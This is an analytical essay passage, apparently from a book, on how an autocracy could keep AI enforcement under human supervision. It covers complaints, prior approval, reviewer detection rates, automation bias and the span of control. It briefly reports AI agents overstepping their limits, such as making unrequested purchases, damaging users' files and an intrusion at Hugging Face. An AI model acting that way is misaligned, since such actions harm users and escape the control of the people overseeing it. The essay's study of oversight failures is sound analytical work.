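Audits and escalation leave the state to find errors, while complaints shift that work to the people the errors hurt. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared these two approaches in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), which defended the US Congress against the charge that it neglected to supervise government agencies. In what they called *police-patrol* oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In *fire-alarm* oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups notice a violation, challenge it and seek a remedy. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer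 fire alarms, because patrols spend a lot of effort on harmless actions and still miss many harmful ones.

The same reasoning partly applies to the invented state. Suppose half of its 10,000 daily errors are too harsh, as when the AI fines the wrong man, and a tenth of the victims complain, producing 500 complaints. Suppose the AI also hurts 300,000 people a day exactly as the ruler intended, and 2 per cent of them complain. The core then receives 6,500 complaints, of which about one in thirteen concerns an error, compared with one in a hundred randomly chosen cases. Reviewing complaints is therefore a good use of reviewers' time, but in this example only 5 per cent of all errors lead to a complaint.

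Fear of reprisal lowers that share, because a complaint tells the authorities who is unhappy with them. Complaining makes sense only if the expected value of the remedy exceeds the trouble of filing plus the expected harm from reprisal. Someone with an even chance of recovering a fine of 100 has an expected gain of 50. If complaining also carries a one in a hundred chance of a reprisal that would cost them 10,000, their expected loss is 100, and they will probably accept the fine and keep quiet.

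Harsh punishment makes everyone more afraid to complain, including people whom the AI punished by mistake, so the fear that makes enforcement effective also discourages people from reporting errors. Errors that affect many people may still reach the core. If only one in a hundred of the ten thousand night workers in the curfew example dares to complain, the core receives a hundred similar complaints in a day.

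In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that the people a system affects may neither own nor operate it, so they need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz could take such channels for granted because Americans had courts and interest groups that the agencies did not control. A ruler can promise that complaining is safe, but nobody can make him keep the promise.

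Hardly anybody complains about an offender whom the system missed. A student who wrongly receives a permit says nothing. A robbery victim may report the robbery, and neighbours may inform on one another, but those reports can be mistaken or motivated by grudges. So complaints mostly concern mistakes that are too harsh. If the core adjusted the AI whenever complaints rose, it would make the AI more lenient and cause more of the mistakes that people rarely report, which could be the ones that threaten the ruler most.

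Real autocracies collect complaints, but the officials who pass them on may leave some out. In *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen compared complaints that Chinese citizens had posted online with the reports that a monitoring agency sent to senior officials. The reports systematically left out complaints of corruption that implicated lower officials or people connected to them. Hybrid enforcement would remove many of the officials who have something to hide, which might improve the ruler's information, but a person or an AI would still have to decide which complaints the core sees.

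Martin Dimitrov, who studied complaints to the authorities in communist Bulgaria, argued in *Vertical Accountability in Communist Regimes* (2013) that a fall in complaints can mean people have stopped expecting anything from the regime. A ruler who saw complaints fall after introducing AI could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the AI.

### Approval before the act

An error does lasting damage if the core recognises it too late. The surest way to stop an error in time is to require approval before the AI acts, because a reviewer who spots a mistake can then refuse. But every act that needs approval has to wait for it, and the core can carefully review only 30,000 acts a day.

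Reviewers can cover more decisions by approving them in batches, but each decision then gets less attention. To cover all one million, each six-minute review would have to include about 33 decisions, which leaves 11 seconds for each. At that speed, a reviewer is mostly approving the AI's description of the batch. If the AI has put the general's permit among routine applications, the reviewer will probably approve it with them.

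Approving a general rule takes this further, because one approval can cover any number of decisions. AI may be well suited to it. When Pochampally gave three models written rules that settled whether to act or ask, they chose correctly in 97.3 to 100 per cent of cases, and the few mistakes were all unnecessary questions. The large gaps in the same research appeared when instructions were ambiguous. Authorisation by rule should therefore work best for decisions the ruler can describe completely in advance, such as a fine for parking in a particular street, and much less well for an order to restrict troublemakers, where the ruler has an idea of whom he means but hasn't written it down. A mistake in the rule affects every case it covers.

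Zhu and Cai describe a range of authority, from giving recommendations, to taking reversible action with approval, to acting directly. A state could place different kinds of decision at different points on that range. It would then depend on the AI, or on whoever drew up the categories, to recognise which kind each case was.

### Correction after the act

The alternative is to let the AI act and correct its mistakes later. People who use AI agents seem to do this more as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users, which suggests that many were still watching. But a programmer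 watches a few agents work on a familiar project, whereas each member of the invented core is responsible for 2,000 decisions a day about strangers.

Whether a later correction comes in time depends on how fast the harm becomes final. Suppose the core takes D days on average to discover an error and that discovery is equally likely at any moment. If the harm becomes final after L days, the share of errors that the core discovers in time is

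1 − e^(−L/D),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 rather than the error rate. With an average delay of ten days, the core would discover 95 per cent of wrong fines before a payment deadline 30 days away. It would discover fewer than 10 per cent of wrong travel bans in time for a funeral the next day, and none of the wrong shootings. A timely correction rate of 90 per cent, as in the earlier examples, is therefore plausible for some kinds of enforcement and impossible for others.

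Delay can also grow without anyone deciding to slow down. If the AI escalates 33,000 cases a day to a core that can review 30,000, the backlog grows by 3,000 a day, and after ten days each new case waits a full day for review. Even a company with every reason to watch its own systems may notice trouble late. OpenAI identified its agents' July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, only days after it happened.

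Irreversible acts are the obvious ones to submit for prior approval. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, an example being an email sent to a customer. The same share in the invented state would be 8,000 decisions a day, and reviewing them all beforehand would take about a quarter of the core's time. But the estimate relies on an AI model's classification, and nearly half of the actions were software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo. The share in policing would probably be much higher. Releasing a prisoner, unlike refunding a fine, does not restore what was taken, and the prisoner may still tell everyone what happened during a week in a cell.

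AI models differ in how cautious they are about irreversible acts. In Pochampally's scenarios, models acted without asking less often when the action was irreversible, but the drop ranged from 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Some acts also become irreversible for reasons the AI cannot see. For example, a travel permit is easy to cancel until its holder has crossed the border.

### What the AI does while it waits

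Prior approval is safe only if nothing terrible happens during the wait. Robotaxis handle this fairly well. When a driverless car cannot determine how to proceed, it can request guidance from a remote worker. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven US companies, several companies said their cars typically pull over to the side of the road if they cannot reach a remote worker in time. The industry calls this a *minimal risk condition*. It is a safe default because a parked car usually harms nobody, but the report notes that it assumes the car can get off the road without help.

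In many coercive tasks, an AI system has no safe default while it waits for a human reviewer. If it is unsure whether to stop a traveller at a border crossing, holding them until the reviewer answers is already a detention, and letting them through may be irreversible. A permit office can leave an application pending, but a person who needs the permit to travel cannot travel in the meantime. With a backlog of several days, the state would in effect confine everyone whose case the AI was unsure about, including loyal officials on urgent business. When a crowd is moving towards the palace, doing nothing for six minutes may be the ruler's worst option.

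The person who answers a request for help can also be wrong. The robotaxi companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but US accident investigators found that a car belonging to Waymo, one of the seven companies, illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The car had requested help, and the worker had answered in time.

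## How well human reviewers catch machine errors

Showing a reviewer an error in time helps only if the reviewer recognises it. In earlier examples, the human core was assumed to recognise either 80 per cent or 13.6 per cent of the errors it sees, and supervision was worth far less to the ruler at the lower rate.

### Anthropic's test of human approval

The figure of 13.6 per cent comes from a test Anthropic published in August 2026. The company was about to stop asking many Claude Code users to approve each of the agent's actions, and to have an automated classifier block the dangerous ones instead. To compare the two approaches, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester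 approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Only 143 testers refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

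The testers added little to the classifier. They stopped only six (about 5 per cent) of the 116 commands that it let through, while it blocked 800 of the 910 that they approved. A person who checks only what a machine has already passed may therefore catch an even smaller share than 13.6 per cent.

With so many testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, but there are other reasons for caution. The testers were working on somebody else's software project, which differs from deciding who may travel, and they had nothing to lose if the command ran. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, in an announcement explaining why customers should accept the new default.

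Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result does not show whether some people are reliably good at refusing such commands. A ruler could test candidates and recruit the good ones if 14 per cent of people nearly always refuse and the rest almost never do, but testing would not help if everyone refuses about one time in seven.

The planted commands were also more obvious than many real errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the classifier, reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic also warned that the classifier does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. The testers in the later study were reviewing while busy with something else, whereas a member of the human core would have no other job.

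In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users' choice of settings suggests impatience more directly. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

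Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those where people approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those that used the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

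### Higher detection rates in other experiments

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got much better results from people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach. They also blocked about 6 per cent of the necessary actions, close to the 5 per cent rate of wrongful reversals assumed earlier for the invented state.

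That average covers large differences between actions. Twenty-seven of the 34 refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only four stopped it from making an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. People seem to let overreach pass when it looks helpful. A zealous reviewer might likewise find it helpful when an AI exceeds its orders by revoking the travel permits of demonstrators' parents.

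Expert reviewers can also miss most errors. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and none of these groups came near 80 per cent.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Attention to a dull task fades quickly. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force because radar operators were missing signals, and he published the classic experiment in 1948. His subjects watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and had to report occasional double steps. They missed about 15 per cent in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second.

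The decline among Anthropic's testers was proportionally much steeper, but fatigue may not explain all of it. If the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most requests, they would have handled a larger share of the late requests than of the early ones.

A reviewer may also lose ability over months or years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI weakens the skills that supervision requires. It builds on an effect that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine does more of the work, its operators get less practice and are less ready to step in when it fails. The paper is a position paper that reviews existing research, and the evidence about AI agents in particular is still early. In the invented state, though, the ten thousand clerks who knew how to decide a permit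 application are gone, and after a few years perhaps nobody in the core will have decided one without the AI.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, affects alert experts too. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

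*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but cautions that the suggestions came from a simulated product. The experiment is worrying for the ruler because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the result can't be explained by rare errors catching an inattentive reader by surprise.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than without AI. The review adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI do not reliably help. A reviewer can check a parking fine against a photograph, but may have no independent way to check an AI's claim that a student is dangerous.

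Automation bias does not appear everywhere. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot, but the comparison does not show whether they would have caught its mistakes. A physician can also question the patient, while a member of the core usually has only a file the AI prepared.

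People also miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

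More recent work has found the same effect in medical images. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When a tenth of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones, even though the experimenters had told them the proportion. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms.

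The rarity of errors in Anthropic's sessions may explain part of the difference between its results and Yan's. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were wrong, while only one request in each Anthropic session was planted as dangerous. But the tasks, the people and the kinds of error also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

### Better AI and worse reviewers

All these mechanisms suggest that reviewers will catch a smaller share of the AI's errors as it improves. With a more reliable AI, they have fewer errors to find, more reason to trust it and less practice in overruling it. A ruler therefore could not rely on the core's first-year detection rate still holding in the third year.

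The ruler is still better off with more accurate AI. Suppose 10 per cent of the cases the core reviews are wrong, and it misses 16 per cent of the errors, as Wolfe's volunteers did. After review, 1.6 per cent of cases are still wrong. If the AI improves until only 1 per cent of cases are wrong, the core misses 30 per cent of the errors, which leaves 0.3 per cent of cases wrong. The AI now makes a tenth as many errors, but about a fifth as many survive review.

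Even if reviewers then missed every error, only 1 per cent of cases would end up wrong, which is still better than before. The result would get worse only if a small improvement in the AI caused a large loss of attention among reviewers. For example, the AI's error rate might fall from 10 to 8 per cent while the share of errors that reviewers miss rose from 16 to 25 per cent. So the ruler usually gains from better AI, although the people who check it contribute less and less.

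An improved AI might stop making routine mistakes with addresses and photographs but still misjudge unusual cases, such as the general's permit. Those errors would be as frequent and dangerous as before, but reviewers would have little reason to look closely because the decisions around them would be correct.

### Sign-off in existing systems

Governments and companies already have people review penalties, denials and even killings that machines propose. Published figures show how long some of these reviews take, but there is much less information about how often reviewers reject the machine's proposal.

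In Baltimore, police officers had to approve each ticket from the city's speed cameras. *Baltimore, Maryland Inspector General Blasts Lack Of Camera Oversight*, an article on TheNewspaper.com, summarises the city inspector general's 2014 findings. The camera companies sent the police 2,500 tickets a day, and two officers each spent about three hours a day reviewing them, or nine seconds per ticket, which the inspector general considered too little.

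WORLD's *Speed trap flap snares Baltimore officials* reports that an earlier audit found more than 10 per cent of the tickets from 37 cameras on one day in 2012 were wrong and another 26 per cent were questionable. The city had issued these tickets, so the officers had presumably approved them.

Some of the errors should have been easy to see. In the ABA Journal's *Lawyer Plans Court Challenge to $40 Speeding Ticket*, a lawyer said his car was obviously stopped at a red light with its brake lights on. Other errors were harder to spot, because large trucks with flat backs could produce false speed readings, and an officer glancing at the photograph would see an ordinary truck.

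In its *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014), the Baltimore Mayor's Office called the audit inconclusive and said that the city had shut the cameras down, cancelled erroneous tickets and paid refunds. None of these accounts gives the number of tickets that officers rejected, so they do not show the officers' detection rate.

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had its doctors approve denials even faster. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents about a system that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments. When the two did not match, a Cigna doctor signed the denial, usually in a batch and without opening the patient's file, former employees said. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, and one doctor denied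 121,000 of them.

At that speed, doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials. At six minutes each, the time assumed for the invented state, they would have spent 30,000. Even a few minutes may be too short for harder cases. In a later ProPublica story (republished by PNHP, a US physicians' organisation), a former Cigna employee recalled doctors complaining that they could not do a good job in the four minutes the company allowed for some requests.

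Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care.

Little is known about how many of these denials were mistakes. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. A later ProPublica story describes a congressional letter that cited a reversal rate of about 80 per cent for Cigna's denials of another type, those of requests for approval before treatment. If the same rate applied to appeals against the bulk denials, Cigna would reverse about 4 per cent of all the bulk denials. The other 96 per cent could still include mistakes, because patients would never have challenged most of them.

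In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the army had checked several hundred of its selections and found about 90 per cent correct. Some said they then spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

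The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. This conflicts with the officers' account. If the officers are right, their check could catch only one kind of error, because any man the system wrongly marked as a militant would pass it.

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, appear to have spent much longer on some cases. The region's Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data about residents and flags some of them as suspicious. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that it sent officials to investigate individuals, gather more information and report whether they seemed suspicious. These officials could collect their own evidence, which the Cigna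 doctors did not do.

According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The authorities detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", the official term for internment camps, and placing another 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents a fabrication.

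The figures, if right, show how much labour this kind of review needs. If each investigation took three hours and the hypothetical core's 500 reviewers worked six hours a day, seven days a week, they could complete 7,000 a week, fewer than a third of the cases in the bulletin. The figures do not show how many people the platform had flagged wrongly by the authorities' own standard, or how many of those mistakes the police noticed.

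A defender of hybrid enforcement could fairly object that Baltimore and Cigna had little reason to look closely, because drivers and patients paid for the mistakes. Baltimore's camera companies earned money for each ticket, and Cigna saved money with each denial. A ruler whose survival depends on catching errors would have more reason to give reviewers enough time. But that applies mainly to errors that threaten the ruler. When the AI fines a powerless person by mistake, the ruler has about as little reason to look closely as Cigna had.

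### What might raise the detection rate

**Fewer and larger decisions.** Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. A core could likewise approve the plan for a whole operation instead of each arrest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this in principle. It shows that when reviewers tire, safety is greatest if the system sends them only some of its actions, because each request uses up attention. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has also argued for asking people only about uncertain or high-impact actions.

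But the figures for plans and single actions do not measure how well people detect errors. People may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, and plans may contain more to object to than single actions do. The AI also may not follow a plan that people have approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate description of what it would do.

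Yan's experiment is direct evidence that sending reviewers fewer requests is not enough to make them catch more errors. One group of 35 people decided in advance whether the assistant could take four kinds of action, such as spending money, freely, never or only after asking each time. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. Yet after statistical adjustment, the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action.

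Most of the difference came from what people approved when asked. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved 66.8 per cent of the overreach it was asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent among people who reviewed every action. Perhaps setting the rules made the group feel it had already taken precautions, although the experiment did not test this. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison was not fully random.

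The information reviewers see may matter as much as how often the system asks them, because a larger decision helps only if they can see its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

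**Planted test cases.** A supervisor can plant known errors in the queue to measure how often reviewers notice them. This may also improve detection by making errors less rare. Epping and colleagues tried this with 290 people who labelled images of blood cells on DiagnosUs, an online platform where users compete to label medical images. A third of the images each person saw were test cases, and people learned afterwards whether they had labelled these correctly. Cancerous cells made up a fifth of the test cases for some people and half for others. Among the unlabelled images, a fifth were cancerous.

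When the share was a fifth, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. Raising the share to half lowered the miss rate but increased false alarms. The planted cases made people more willing to call a cell cancerous, which does not by itself mean they got better at telling cancerous cells from non-cancerous ones.

A higher false alarm rate could lead reviewers to wrongly flag many more correct decisions in the invented state, where correct decisions greatly outnumber errors in a random sample. Test cases also take time. If they made up a third of the 30,000 daily reviews, the core would review only 20,000 real cases. A core that picks cases at random would then catch more errors than it did without test cases only if its detection rate rose by more than half, from 13.6 per cent to over 20.4 per cent.

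Reviewers may also learn to spot the errors planted to test them instead of real ones. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend planted errors, warn that monitoring reviewers amounts to workplace surveillance and that such measures tend to lose their value once people work towards them. In a dictatorship, a reviewer who fears punishment for missing a test might reject anything doubtful.

Reviewers could be required to record their own decision before seeing the AI's, so that its answer does not influence them. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of slowing people down in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People using these designs relied less on wrong AI advice than when the system only added an explanation. They still relied on it some of the time, and they disliked the designs that helped most. A core that disliked its tools could find ways round them, as Claude Code's users did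 by switching off the permission checks.

Adding more reviewers to each case is another form of independence, but it can increase some errors. When Epping and colleagues combined the judgements of seven students by majority vote, most error rates fell, but two appeared to rise. These were the share of cancerous cells missed when only a tenth of the cells were cancerous, and the false alarm rate when nine-tenths were. In both cases, students on average were already wrong more than half the time about the rarer kind of cell, and a majority vote made that worse.

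If each reviewer detects 13.6 per cent of errors, a majority of three independent reviewers would catch only about 5 per cent. If any one of the three could stop a decision, they would catch about 35 per cent, but they would also stop about 14 per cent of correct decisions, assuming that each reviewer wrongly stops 5 per cent. If cases are selected for review at random, the three reviewers would catch more errors by working on different cases.

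A better way to combine judgements is to ask each person for a probability instead of a yes or no. On DiagnosUs, when a fifth of the test cases were cancerous, majority decisions from groups of nine missed 28 per cent of the cancers. When people gave probabilities and the researchers corrected these statistically against the test cases, groups of nine missed about 9 per cent and raised false alarms on about 3 per cent of healthy cells. This method needs nine judgements per case, so the core could decide only about 3,300 cases a day. It also requires test cases with known answers, which are easier to collect for blood cells than for political loyalty.

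**Rotation and breaks.** Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks, but present no new test of them.

Rest is worth the lost time only if attention fades quickly enough. Mackworth's subjects caught about 85 per cent of signals when fresh and about 75 per cent when tired, so halving their working time would have lowered the total they caught. The share caught by Anthropic's testers fell from 17 to 5 per cent, so a reviewer like that would catch more errors by working half the time. But even fresh testers approved five out of six dangerous commands, which rest cannot fix. Moving reviewers between subjects can also make them miss errors, since somebody who reviewed travel permits last month may not know which traffic fines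 look odd.

### Whether loyal reviewers are more careful

None of the experiments described here measured loyalty, so they cannot show whether it makes reviewers more careful, as a ruler might hope, or just more willing to approve. Anthropic's testers, Yan's volunteers and the students who sorted blood cells had no personal attachment to anyone who would benefit from their work.

The experiments suggest that wanting to be right does not by itself make reviewers accurate. On DiagnosUs, the most accurate people won up to $30 in each contest, yet individuals missed more than a third of the cancers when most of the test cases were healthy. The prizes may have helped, but there was no group without prizes for comparison. The very experienced radiologists had professional reasons to get the diagnosis right, but they were correct less than half the time when the AI was wrong.

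Loyalty could also affect which errors a reviewer is willing to correct. If the AI gives a known opponent a travel permit, a loyal reviewer has good reason to cancel it. If it wrongly fines a man for attending an illegal meeting, cancelling the fine means siding with a suspect against the ruler's own system. A reviewer who worries about looking disloyal may let the fine stand, even though the ruler would want it cancelled. The core might then catch a fairly high share of the errors that are too lenient but very few of those that are too harsh.

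Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI need to want to do the job well, have the skill to do it and gain from doing it properly. A loyal reviewer might want to do the job well but still lack the skill to recognise a false match between two faces. Baltimore had trouble finding qualified people even without a loyalty test. Burns (2015) reported for the radio station WYPR that an employee on the camera programme wrote that he did not know how to do the job and asked for his old one back. According to a city official, his superior replied that there was nobody else to send.

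## How many AI systems one person can supervise

Even careful reviewers have limited time, so each can supervise only a limited number of AI systems. The *span of control* is the number of subordinates, human or AI, that one supervisor can oversee effectively. A wider span allows a smaller human core.

### Span of control in human organisations

The management consultant V. A. Graicunas made a mathematical case for small teams in *Relationship in Organization* (1933). He counted every relationship a manager might have to think about: with each subordinate alone, with each possible group of subordinates, and between one subordinate and another. With n subordinates, the total is

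n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

Graicunas counted the relationships a manager has to supervise, including those with each subordinate, with groups of subordinates, and between the subordinates themselves. A manager with five subordinates has 100 of these relationships, and a sixth subordinate raises the number to 222. Graicunas concluded that managers should have no more than four or five subordinates.

Graicunas's formula counts relationships that could exist, whether or not they ever need attention. Most bulk work creates hardly any that do, because an AI system that fines a driver on one street doesn't need to coordinate with the system that fines a driver on the next. His argument fits better when subordinates interfere with one another, as several units might when they surround a crowd.

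The economist Luis Garicano offered a more useful model in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Workers solve the problems they know how to solve and pass the others up to a manager who knows more. Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and passes up a share p of them, and the manager spends h hours on each problem received. With n workers, the manager receives np problems an hour, which take nph hours to deal with. The manager has only one hour per hour, so nph cannot exceed 1, and the largest possible span is

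n = 1/(hp).

If workers refer 2 per cent of their problems to a manager, and each of these takes the manager half an hour, the manager can supervise 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100, workers. Together, the hundred workers refer two problems an hour, which take up all of the manager's time.

The span shrinks when workers are faster. Suppose AI systems replace the hundred workers and deal with a problem in 36 seconds instead of an hour. Each system now handles 100 problems an hour and passes two of them up, which is enough to fill the manager's time. The span has fallen from 100 to 1, even though the AI is as reliable as the workers were. The manager could supervise a hundred such systems only if they passed up no more than 0.02 per cent of their problems.

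The number of AI systems per person is therefore a poor measure of how much someone supervises, and the number of decisions per person is a better one. In the invented state, each reviewer covers 2,000 decisions a day. If human clerks each made 100 decisions a day, one reviewer would cover 20 clerks. If copies of an AI system each made 10,000 decisions a day, each copy would need five reviewers. The reviewers would do the same work in both cases.

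Garicano's model also assumes that workers know when they are stuck. At a span of 100, answering workers' questions takes all of the manager's time, leaving none to look for mistakes that nobody asked about. AI systems make many such mistakes, as the tests of overconfidence showed. If the manager spends half of each day on random audits, the span falls to 50.

### Fan-out and robot swarms

Robotics researchers have their own version of the span of control, called *fan-out*. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, credit it to a 2003 proposal by Olsen and Goodrich. *Neglect time* is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum, and *interaction time* is how long the operator needs to set it going again. Fan-out is

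(neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

If a robot can work alone for nine minutes after one minute of an operator's attention, one operator can run ten robots by attending to each in turn.

This is nearly the same result as Garicano's. In his example, a worker goes 50 hours on average between questions, and each question takes half an hour. That gives a fan-out of 50.5/0.5, or 101, compared with Garicano's 100. The results differ by one because a robot is idle while its operator attends to it, whereas Garicano's workers carry on with other problems.

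Fan-out depends on what the operator counts as acceptable. A ruler who tolerates more mistakes can ignore each AI system for longer and so needs fewer supervisors. Fan-out also depends on whether the robots can work independently. Taranta and colleagues describe an operator who has two robots push the corners of a box and must keep switching between them to keep the box straight. The operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if they work independently, but it can grow faster if they must coordinate, a concern Graicunas also raised about supervising people.

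OFFSET, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, tested very large spans of control by sending swarms of small drones and ground robots through mock towns at army training sites. At the programme's last field exercise, in November 2021, Taranta and colleagues had one user control 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They describe an earlier system, in which a team of two controlled fifty drones, as a forerunner.

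A second team at the same exercise measured the workload of its two swarm commanders, who took shifts in a virtual reality headset. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They used an algorithm to estimate each commander's workload from measurements such as speech and physical effort. Only 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 estimates showed overload. However, the commanders crossed the overload threshold often, and both had trained on the system.

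The commanders could manage this many robots because they rarely directed them individually. They loaded a plan made before the mission, or told a group to survey a building, and software picked robots that had suitable cameras and were close enough. When a drone's battery ran low, another could replace it without an order. Hybrid enforcement could copy this up to a point. An official could order a cordon around a district and let the machines determine their own positions.

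But the exercises left out the hardest part of policing, which is judging whether someone is dangerous. Printed tags stood in for hostile fighters, civilians and explosives, and the robots looked up each tag's meaning in a table. The workload figures also do not measure how many wrong actions a commander would have noticed. The span of 174 is therefore how many robots one person can direct, and that person could probably catch the mistakes of far fewer.

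The number of robots also changes during a mission, as some fail and others join. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect people. They recruited 34 members of the public online, 16 for one study and 18 for another. Each participant watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In every clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7.

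When the swarm grew by two or four drones, people generally reported the same or a lower workload than those who had already been watching a swarm of the new size. When it shrank by two or four, they tended to report the same or a higher workload, as if the effort of watching the larger swarm had carried over. These small changes had little effect on accuracy. When the swarm changed by eight drones, the differences in workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. One participant said that going from few drones to many "increased my stress and decreased performance".

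The study was small, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most such monitoring. They also consider it impractical to name one swarm size that a person can manage, because the limit varies so much with the task and the robots' behaviour. Still, the experiment suggests that how many systems a person can supervise depends partly on how abruptly the work arrives. Someone who copes with 24 drones added gradually may do worse when 16 appear at once.

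### Waymo's remote assistants

Robotaxis provide better evidence about everyday supervision, because they operate around the clock among people who have not agreed to be in an experiment. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The number driving per assistant must be lower at quiet hours, when many cars are parked or charging.

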